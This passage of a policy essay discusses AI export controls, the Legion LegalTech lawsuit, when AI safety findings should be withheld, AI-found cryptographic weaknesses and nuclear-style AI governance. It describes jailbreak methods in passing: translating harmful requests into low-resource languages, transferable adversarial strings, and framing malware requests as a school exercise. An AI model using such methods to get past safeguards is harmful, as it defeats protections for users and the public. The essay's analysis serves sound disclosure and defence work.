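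If the First Amendment applied, the order would largely fall short of the safeguards that courts expect of a licensing system. It gave no public standard for approval, and Anthropic had to persuade the government to grant a licence. The government acted fairly quickly, and Anthropic could in principle have sued. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual law for challenging federal agencies, so a company has fewer grounds for a challenge.

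Some people also suspected that the government was targeting Anthropic. In February, after a dispute with the company, the Department of War had declared it a supply chain risk, and President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its products. In August a federal judge ruled against those measures. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's record as "slim". Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that a separate, narrower case was still pending in an appeals court. The dispute does not show why Commerce acted in June, and officials had a plausible security concern. But because they did not explain their reasons, it was harder to rule out a political motive.

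### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

A customer challenged the order before Anthropic did. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and has employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order cancelled. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed that the shutdown had done it "existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

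According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws. A ruling could have settled whether remote access to a model is an export, but the government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, complained in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that an agency could still shut off commercial AI without warning.

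In both the *Progressive* and Bernstein cases, the government gave up or relaxed its restriction before a higher court could issue a lasting decision. This was a good result for the magazine and for Bernstein, but it left officials free to make the same legal claims again.

### Rules in force by December 2026

In November 2026 the Commerce Department addressed remote access again, this time to computing power. BIS (2026) announced a rule, effective 19 November, meant to stop companies from getting around chip export limits by renting chips in another country. The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

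The new rule mainly concerns data centres that serve companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or certain other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows the centre will give such a company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s.

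| Measure | What it covered | What it required | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Powerful general-purpose models | Reports to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Advanced chips, and unpublished weights of the largest models | A licence for many exports | The government never enforced it and ended it in November 2026 |
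| Commerce letter, June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including remote use | A licence for access by any foreign national | The government lifted it after 18 days |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Advanced chips in data centres that serve certain foreign companies | A licence above a set amount of computing power | In force |

The November rule avoids some of the difficulty of judging what a model is for, because it limits the computing power that particular companies can rent. It also has a more conventional legal basis than the June letter, since chips are physical goods that export law already covers. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to say its rules did not cover renting out computing power. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra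 authority. A data-centre company could cite both facts in a challenge to the rule.

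## Which safety information should be kept secret?

AI companies and outside researchers regularly have to decide how much to publish about a model's dangers and defences, and in most cases the choice is legally theirs. This safety information, which includes test results, known flaws, safeguard designs and incident reports, is itself dual-use in the benefit-harm sense. Suppose a tester finds that a public model refuses to write malicious software unless the user says it is for a school exercise. Customers, regulators and rival developers would benefit from knowing this, but so would a criminal, who would learn which model to use and how to phrase the request.

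### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011) for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The danger may lie in details, such as the genome of a deadly virus, or in a general idea, such as the knowledge that an atomic bomb is possible.

Bostrom also described attention hazards, in which someone makes public knowledge more dangerous by pointing to it. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

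Hazardous information may still be worth publishing if it helps defenders more than attackers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe proposed a way to compare how much publication helps each side. They ask whether attackers would have learned the information anyway and whether attackers could use it. They ask the same about defenders, and also how many more people would work on a defence, whether a good defence exists, and how hard it would be to spread.

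A simplified version shows what secrecy gains and costs. Suppose attackers can use a weakness k days after someone publishes it, but would need s days to find it themselves. Defenders need r_public days to repair it if everyone knows about it and r_private days if only a few people do. If the attackers are faster than the defenders in both cases, people are exposed for

r_public − k days with publication, and r_private − s days with secrecy

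Secrecy is therefore better when

s − k > r_private − r_public

Secrecy is worthwhile if it delays attackers by more than it delays defenders. The PHP flaw of 2026 was a good case for secrecy. With AI tools, k would have been close to zero, while s could have been long, since even PHP's own developers had not found an attack. The repair depended on a few people who knew PHP's engine well, so publicity would hardly have sped it up.

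Telephone fraud with cloned voices is a good case for openness, at least about the danger, because everyone with a telephone needs the warning and a warning to that many people can't be kept secret.

Shevlane and Dafoe cautioned AI researchers against simply copying the practice in software security, where people who find a flaw usually publish it after the maker has had time to repair it. This works because the maker can write a repair and computers can install it. But many harmful uses of AI, such as imitating a grandson's voice to deceive his grandfather, target people or institutions, and a software update can't stop them from being deceived or harmed.

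### Finding, method and severity

Researchers can often report that something is possible, such as getting past a filter, and how much harm it could cause, to whom and how soon, without publishing the method. For example, a researcher warning about voice cloning needs to explain that it is possible and how severe the harm could be, but does not need to release the software.

Sometimes reporting a safety finding also tells people how to exploit it. Yong, Menghini and Bach reported in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) that OpenAI's model would often answer harmful requests translated into Zulu or other languages with little text online. Anyone who heard this could try the same attack with a free translation tool.

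Shevlane and Dafoe's test gives different results for different kinds of AI information. The last column below is a judgement about the usual case, and a particular model or flaw may need different treatment.

| Information | What attackers gain | What defenders gain, and how soon | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model with dangerous skills | The whole capability, without a request filter | They can study and adapt the model at once, but nobody can recall the copies | Withhold while the skills are well ahead of what anyone can already download |
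| Training methods | Little at first, unless they have chips and data | Other researchers can check and improve the methods over months or years | Publish most, especially methods that make models safer |
| Dangerous-capability results | They learn which models are worth stealing or jailbreaking | Officials and other companies can start preparing at once | Publish the finding and severity, but not the most dangerous questions and answers |
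| Red-team transcripts | Sometimes usable instructions | Mainly useful to the developer and a few evaluators | Share in confidence and publish edited extracts |
| Safeguard designs | Some help in looking for gaps, and much more if they learn the exact settings | Other developers can copy good designs and critics can find weak ones | Publish the general design and withhold the settings |
| Jailbreak reports | A method that they may be able to use the same day | The developer can often change its filter within weeks | Tell the affected developers first and publish after the repair |
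| Incident reports | Techniques that worked, and signs of what the company can detect | Other possible victims can check their systems at once | Publish quickly, without details that would help attackers avoid detection |

Jailbreaks are the closest AI equivalent of software flaws. Anthropic tightened Fable 5's filter for every user within about three weeks of the model's release. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do the same, so delaying publication of a jailbreak would help less.

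Fixing a jailbreak in one developer's models may also leave other developers' models vulnerable. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of apparently meaningless text that stopped models from refusing harmful requests. The same strings often worked on commercial models from several companies. The researchers rightly warned the companies before publishing. But someone who reports such a jailbreak to only one developer gives the others no chance to respond.

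### The dispute over H5N1 influenza

In 2011 American officials tried to get two groups of biologists to publish their findings without their methods. The groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

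In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Vaccine researchers and health officials would get the details privately.

No system existed for sharing the full methods of the H5N1 studies only with people who needed them. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set one up quickly, and favoured full publication after a delay. Laboratories in countries with H5N1 outbreaks wanted to know which mutations to look for in birds. Those mutations were also the most sensitive part of the methods, so a version that left them out would have been of little use to these laboratories.

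Outsiders also had trouble judging how dangerous the virus was. Fouchier had described it as probably one of the most dangerous that anyone could make. He later explained that the ferrets that caught it through the air had not died, but few people could check this while the paper was unpublished.

In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's, and both had appeared by the end of June. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before his paper was published.

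The board reversed its advice after the papers were revised to explain the risks and benefits more clearly, so its first advice may still have been right. But publishing only part of the papers was impractical without a way to get the rest to the people who needed it. AI companies are better prepared because they already have lists of vetted defenders from their trusted-access programmes.

### Safeguards Information

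American nuclear law has a category between public and classified information, called Safeguards Information, that covers the defences of civilian plants. Congress created it in 1980 by adding section 147 to the Atomic Energy Act. The category includes alarm layouts and plans for responding to an attack. People can see this information without the security clearance that Restricted Data requires, but they need a work-related reason and a background check, and can face penalties for disclosing it.

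Power companies create and keep much of this information under rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors. Congress told the commission to apply the minimum restrictions needed and to report every quarter on how it was using this authority. The commission stages mock attacks on power stations and publishes how often the defenders failed each year, but not the weaknesses that let the attackers in.

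A similar category for AI could cover filter settings, unpatched jailbreaks and the details of how companies protect their model weights. It would be narrower than the vague "sensitive but unclassified" label that the Fink committee opposed for biology.

However, secrecy would do more harm in AI. The alarm layout of one nuclear power station is of little use to anyone else, while a good AI safeguard design can help every developer. Outside researchers also regularly find faults in safeguards that companies thought were sound. A secrecy category that covered general designs as well as exact settings would prevent much of this sharing and outside testing.

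### What companies publish and what they may redact

Companies usually describe a model's tests in a system card published with the model. In 2026 they have mostly published conclusions, summary scores and general descriptions of the safeguards, and withheld dangerous test questions, full harmful answers and exact filter settings. In its card for Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic explains the two stages of the cybersecurity filter but omits the details needed to rebuild it.

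Anthropic itself learns little about how its models perform in the National Nuclear Security Administration's tests on nuclear weapons. It wrote in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that it does not publish the results and that the agency gives it only general measures and guidance.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. They may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

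Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Californians cannot obtain these reports through the public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymized summary each year.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office their full safety framework and model reports. They also publish summaries where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, leaving out details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

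The European arrangement makes redactions easier to check because officials routinely receive the full text, whereas SB 53 mainly requires the company to keep the unredacted version. Both allow redactions for commercial as well as safety reasons. A trade secret may deserve protection, but Shevlane and Dafoe's test does not justify hiding a result merely because a competitor could use it.

### Can companies keep these secrets?

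Withholding information from the public does little good if a foreign government can steal it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND defined five levels of security for weights. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers making limited efforts, and level 3 criminal groups and many insiders. Level 4 should stop the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and level 5 their top-priority ones.

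On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or slightly below it. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the ratings, according to Daily Sabah. Anthropic had already admitted part of the problem in an August risk report. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), the company called its security insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state-backed hackers, and said no leading developer had reached the level required. Anthropic's disclosure is a good example of publishing a finding without a method, since a foreign spy would learn little from it that they did not already suspect.

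Better security at OpenAI and Anthropic would be expensive. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, said it would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more closely and limiting what employees can see (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Rosen also thinks the companies need the government's classified assessments of who might attack them.

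Anthropic told a newspaper it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work, according to the Israeli report *חשש בארה"ב* (ynet). OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

If the ratings are right, secrecy at these companies can delay criminals and rival firms but may not stop a capable intelligence service. The public and independent researchers would then lack information that a hostile government had.

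### The lattice papers of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on encryption, with results it had found using unreleased Claude models. The papers concerned lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some modern codes rely on how hard it is to find particular points in such a grid, such as the one closest to the centre. A large quantum computer could break most of the public-key encryption now in use, so governments want people to switch to codes that should resist one. Two of the American standards for these codes, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices, which have extra mathematical patterns that make the codes more efficient.

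The main result was a quantum algorithm that is asymptotically faster than earlier attacks on some of the underlying problems, meaning that it is faster for large enough keys. It may still be far slower at the sizes people use. Suppose an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps for a key of size n, and a new one takes 2^(n/2 + 1000). The new attack is faster only when n is more than 2,000. At n = 500, the old attack takes 2⁵⁰⁰ steps and the new one takes 2¹²⁵⁰.

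Anthropic's algorithm is just as impractical at real key sizes. Outside researchers told NPR that it would require at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, and therefore a machine with many more atoms than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). Anthropic still considered ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest systems available, but had less long-term confidence in structured lattices. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the other three papers made Anthropic more confident in unstructured lattices.

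Anthropic had sent drafts to outside cryptographers on 16 November and had also shared them with the US government. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers, assessed the work and recommended that everyone keep moving to the new standards. It expected others to improve the attack soon and advised combining codes based on different mathematics, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

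By Shevlane and Dafoe's test, this was an easy case for full publication. No attacker has a computer that could use the method, and defenders have years to respond. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because codes become trustworthy by surviving such attempts.

The trouble came before publication, when word of a finding got out without a clear account of its severity. On 26 November *Nature* published an article about a rumour that AI had cracked internet encryption. Three days later, an Anthropic security engineer posted a link to the review group's website, which promised a statement. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), he then had to explain that the post was not an announcement.

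The same day, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title. A hash hides its input only if nobody can guess it, because anyone can hash likely titles until one matches. The standard defence is to add random text to the title before hashing it. Hoskinson had not done so, and by the next morning someone had worked out the title, according to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

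The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asked afterwards why people like him had been left to assure the public that cryptocurrencies were safe. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) puts more of the blame on commentators who did not wait for the disclosure. Both have a point, but Anthropic could have said early on that the results did not threaten systems in use. That would have meant trusting its own tests or the reviewers' first impressions, but it would have revealed almost nothing about the method.

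### The discoveries that remain secret

On 2 December, two days after Anthropic's papers, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. AI companies had privately told the government about unpublished weaknesses in cryptography already in use, and the NSA called this a significant threat. An American official confirmed that the warning did not concern the lattice papers, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

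In a second, much calmer statement that day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption.

The two statements are compatible, partly because they were meant for different readers. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has a simple rule for when encrypted data are at risk. Let S be the number of years the data must stay secret, M the years it will take to replace the old encryption, and B the years until someone can break it. There is a problem if

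S + M > B

American and British authorities aim to finish the change by the start of 2031, which makes M about four years. A payment code that expires within a minute is at risk only if someone can break the encryption within those four years. A diplomatic message that must stay secret for 25 years is at risk if anyone can break the encryption within 29 years, because a spy could copy a message sent just before the change is finished and read it later. The NSA said adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later. An AI discovery that reduces B could therefore be urgent for diplomats long before it puts shoppers' payments at risk.

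Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a joint statement supporting the call to change encryption. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, confirmed that the government or the companies had briefed his firm. He called the matter a big deal but would not give details, according to WPXI.

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic revealed that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the new American standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Both companies planned to finish changing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

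Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The article also reports that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research unless small teams did it in close coordination with the agency.

It is still unclear how serious the problem is. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report that suggests a more serious problem than the official statements do. If the report is right, computing power may be the main remaining obstacle to breaking encryption, and governments can buy that. But the public evidence does not show that anyone has broken a widely used encryption method.

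The companies had good reasons to withhold the method. Thousands of organisations have to replace their encryption, too many to warn in private, so officials had to publish the finding. But the replacement already exists, and a bank can install it without knowing how the attack works. Publishing the method would have helped attackers much more than most defenders.

Secrecy still has drawbacks. A hospital with hundreds of old systems might want to know which codes are weakest so that it can replace those first. Independent cryptographers cannot check the companies' claim that the new standards do not share the weakness. Defenders may also reveal something by what they do. According to thezvi's timeline, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used form of encryption. This may be a clue to the secret, although quantum computers were already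 a good reason to replace P-256.

It is also unclear how long the secret will last. Two companies made such discoveries within months, and they warned that American laboratories were not the only ones doing research. They may not have found the same weakness, but other developers with similar models now know that the search is worthwhile, so s, in the earlier notation, may be short. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that testing codes makes them stronger, and OpenAI and Anthropic cite her view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. Delaying publication helps defenders only if they use the time to change their systems, and pausing the research itself could leave them unaware of the next weakness.

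### Does secrecy protect companies from scrutiny?

A company that is allowed to withhold dangerous details can also use that freedom to hide a weak test, a slow repair or a careless release. Outsiders often can't tell whether the secrecy is justified, because the evidence that would justify it is also secret.

An incident that Anthropic reported in November 2025 shows the difficulty. The company said that hackers backed by the Chinese government had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80–90% of the work. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic for disclosing this but asked how it had discovered the attack and identified the attackers, and which organisations they had targeted (Fox Business, *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*). Homeland Security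 Newswire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025) also noted that Anthropic had not explained how it detected or attributed the attack.

There are good reasons to keep some of this private. Hackers who knew how Anthropic had caught them could avoid the same mistakes, and victims may not want publicity. But the claim about China was a serious accusation, which the Chinese embassy denied, and readers had to take the company's word for it.

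Governments can also use secrecy to avoid scrutiny. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the agency's role to "a secret regulatory regime". According to Constantin's account of the report, the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. Some of those decisions may have been wise, but neither voters nor most competitors can examine the reasons for them.

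Full publication would remove this problem but would also help attackers, so a better answer is to show the withheld information to independent people. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has called for outside evaluators to have access to companies' internal systems, partly so that they can judge the companies' safeguards. To be credible, these evaluators would need to be free to publish conclusions the company disliked.

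Some of the evidence is classified, so ordinary evaluators could not see all of it. Hersman proposes a permanent centre where cleared staff from companies and the government could share secret information about threats. Companies would learn which dangers were realistic, and agencies would learn how people were trying to misuse models. The centre would solve a real problem, but a body that companies and intelligence agencies run together in secret would need outside supervision. Hersman's plan includes protections for civil liberties, and a public record of how often the centre restricted information would also help.

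Rules about redaction could be stricter too. Nuclear officials are not allowed to classify information to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, and AI companies could accept the same limit. They could also set a date for reviewing each redaction, since a jailbreak that no longer works on any current model is rarely worth hiding.

Uncertain findings need regular updates. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* compares the encryption scare with the asteroid 2024 YR4. In February 2025 the European Space Agency estimated a 2.8% chance that the asteroid would hit Earth in 2032, then lowered the estimate to 0.001% a week later after more observations. People could follow the change because the agency published dated estimates and explained them. Companies could publish similar updates about a secret flaw, stating what they know, what they are withholding and what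 users should do, without revealing the method.

OpenAI and Anthropic's claim that they "promptly reported" the encryption weaknesses would be a good place to start independent review. The public cannot check the claim because the companies have withheld the dates. An independent reviewer with access to their records could publish the number of days they waited without revealing when or how the weaknesses were found.

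## Should AI be governed as nuclear technology is?

Some supporters of nuclear-style rules for AI want to copy the limits on who may hold plutonium and enriched uranium, while others want to copy the secrecy of the weapons laboratories or the inspection of civilian plants. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example for AI, and Sam Altman and colleagues at OpenAI have called for an agency on the same scale. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn cite both statements, but they think the comparison leads governments to expect too much.

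Much of the dispute is about facts. The two sides disagree about whether advanced chips are scarce in the way enriched uranium is, how long a new capability stays exclusive to the companies that first develop it, and whether defenders do better when everyone has that capability.

### The case for nuclear-style control

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the broadest case for governing AI like nuclear technology. Its writers are Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They worry about how much damage a few people could do. If a model could guide a small group through making a new disease, the threat of retaliation might not stop them, and a vaccine would come too late for many victims. The remaining defense is to keep such groups from getting the capability, as governments try to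 do with plutonium. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want governments to track advanced chips, prevent the theft of model weights, and make sure that publicly available models have safeguards.

"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts deterrence between great powers. A government that saw a rival close to a decisive lead in AI could sabotage the rival's project, at first with cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. Fear of this should discourage every government from trying to dominate the others. The paper calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It requires each government to judge how close its rivals are, which is far harder than recognising a missile launch because training a harmless model looks much like training a dangerous one.

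Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for secrecy in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that an American lead over China would also provide a margin of safety. A developer that is a year ahead can stop for a few months to fix a dangerous problem, but if spies steal its weights or its main training methods, the lead disappears and stopping becomes much harder. Since he did not think a private company could protect itself against a determined intelligence service, he wanted the government to help with isolated data centres, strict vetting and other protections normally found in secret programmes.

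Later events support his view that security was weak. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group got into Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic launched its restricted programme, using access the company had given a contractor. Unauthorised use of a model is less serious than copying its weights, but a foreign government would presumably have tried harder than this group did. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing weights and so has fuller access to some American models than Washington does, though he does not document a theft.

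Aschenbrenner's remedy has a drawback that Leo Szilard described to the Senate in 1945, when he said that keeping scientists apart had delayed the atomic bomb. Strict secrecy between AI laboratories could slow safety research in the same way. A secrecy rule that covered only model weights would slow that research much less, because researchers can discuss most safety methods without sharing the weights.

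In prepared remarks to an Amazon conference on 30 June 2026, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of the leading AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons" (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, 2026). The US government had restricted two of Anthropic's models that month, and AFP interpreted the remark as a tacit defence of that policy (*CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*, The Straits Times).

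The prepared text of Ratcliffe's speech does not propose any nuclear-style controls. Most of the speech was about getting new technology to CIA officers faster. He said the agency had made nearly 400 acquisitions in six months, which would once have taken several years, and that it could not wait for a "risk-free approach". His comparison is a claim about how powerful AI is, and could be used to justify an arms race as easily as a treaty.

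An unsigned American policy paper from November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, borrows from nuclear safety instead. It argues that the United States does not let companies decide for themselves how to secure nuclear material or deadly germs, but does let them decide which AI models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It proposes three changes:

- Federal agencies and the Department of Energy's laboratories would agree on a scale of hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and officials would publish it within six months.
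- Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access, and check the safeguards while a model was still being built.
- AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would need independent testing. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil penalties and liability for the harm.

This plan avoids many of the usual objections to the nuclear comparison because it does not depend on keeping AI scarce. Its weak point is the hazard scale. The Department of Energy assigns its nuclear facilities to hazard categories largely by how much radioactive material they contain and how far an accident could spread it. An operator can weigh that material, but examiners would have to estimate an AI model's hazard from tests, and the hazard could change after release if users gave the model better tools or found a new way to instruct it.

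Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for leading developers, admits that more powerful models are harder to oversee. She told AP, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), that it is also getting harder to understand why they act as they do. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more confident that governments can limit development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Embedded examiners have a better chance of verifying such limits than the foreign inspectors Vaynman and Volpe had in mind, because a government has less reason to fear its own staff seeing what is on a company's servers.

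### The case against

Horowitz and Kahn give three reasons why AI is unlike nuclear technology.

AI is far more general than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and for governments the most important use of a chain reaction is still a bomb. AI has uses in almost every industry, and even armed forces mostly want it for work such as planning and analysis. Horowitz and Kahn accept that a model might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but argue that more physics PhDs would too, and nobody regulates degrees like weapons. The comparison is somewhat weak because a model can be copied in minutes, without the years of training that each new physicist needs.

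AI also lacks an ingredient that a few governments can keep from everyone else. Horowitz and Kahn describe nuclear non-proliferation as an export cartel whose members supply countries that want energy and refuse those that want bombs. Such a cartel works only if the countries it refuses cannot get the product elsewhere.

Finally, the strategic value of AI increases gradually. A country's first nuclear weapon transforms its position, even if the weapon is old and crude. An old AI model gives its owner no such advantage over a country with a new one. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might give its first owner a lasting lead, but they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

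The results from Mythos Preview are evidence both for and against this last argument. The jump in working Firefox exploits between two Anthropic models looks like a threshold, but Epoch AI's broader comparison put Mythos Preview only months ahead of the earlier trend. A model can therefore gain one skill suddenly while its developer's overall lead stays small and temporary.

Horowitz and Kahn would rather adapt existing bodies that set standards for widely used technology, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. These bodies can be strict. A drug company, for example, may not sell a new medicine until officials approve it. The argument against non-proliferation is therefore compatible with licensing, and the November framework's embedded examiners would fit either approach.

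Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to non-proliferation on other grounds in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that many people already know how to train models and that training keeps getting cheaper, so a government would need ever more intrusive rules to keep capable models scarce. If the rules worked, a few companies would control the technology, and a flaw in one of their models could affect everyone who relied on it. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening many separate defences so that no single failure causes a disaster.

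Their example is a fraudulent email. A model asked for a persuasive message lacks the information to distinguish a legitimate business from a scam. The recipient's email provider has more information, such as the sender's address and thousands of similar messages, and the browser or the bank may still stop the fraud later. These defences work whichever model or person wrote the email.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose title mocks the habit of putting a probability on an AI catastrophe, also favours more ordinary measures. Its two writers come from environmental debates and claim no special knowledge of AI. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones and require less sweeping measures than either the alarmed or their critics suggest. They agree that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own.

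### Using the delay before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, takes a position between these camps. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that a new capability is at first so expensive that only a few companies have it, but then becomes cheap enough for almost anyone. She calls the period in between an "adaptation buffer". Trying to extend this buffer forever would fail and might require authoritarian controls, but people can use it to prepare.

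Horowitz and Kahn write that export controls give a country a window of time and that the question is what to do with it. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may be temporary. It wants governments to put advanced models in defenders' hands and to require developers, hosting services and users to secure their systems. OpenAI would gain customers from such a policy, but the case for using the time doesn't depend on the company's motives.

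A restriction can also waste the time it is meant to give defenders if it keeps some of them out. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, Anthropic had shared Mythos Preview with 50 organisations when it proposed adding another 70. The White House opposed the expansion because of national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the extra organisations. Anthropic later expanded the programme, but the organisations that had been waiting had already lost part of the time the restriction was supposed to give them.

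Hersman thinks the next warning may concern biology, where preparation is harder. Cyberattacks are common, and companies already have ways to share information about them, whereas biological attacks are rare, and most of what governments know about potential attackers is secret. She describes the government's intervention in June 2026 as a "pickup game", in which officials and Anthropic improvised the rules without a shared set of facts.

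Companies could design their request filters and tests using what they learned at her proposed centre for sharing threat information. She argues that existing voluntary bodies cannot do the centre's job because they lack the legal powers, secure computers and staff with security clearances. Her proposal would apply nuclear-style clearances and secrecy to information about attackers, but not to the models themselves.

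### Are advanced chips a counterpart to enriched uranium?

Training a leading model takes a very large number of advanced chips, and few companies can make them. Nvidia dominates their design, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best ones, and TSMC depends on machines from a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML. In this respect chips may be easier to control than uranium, which many countries mine.

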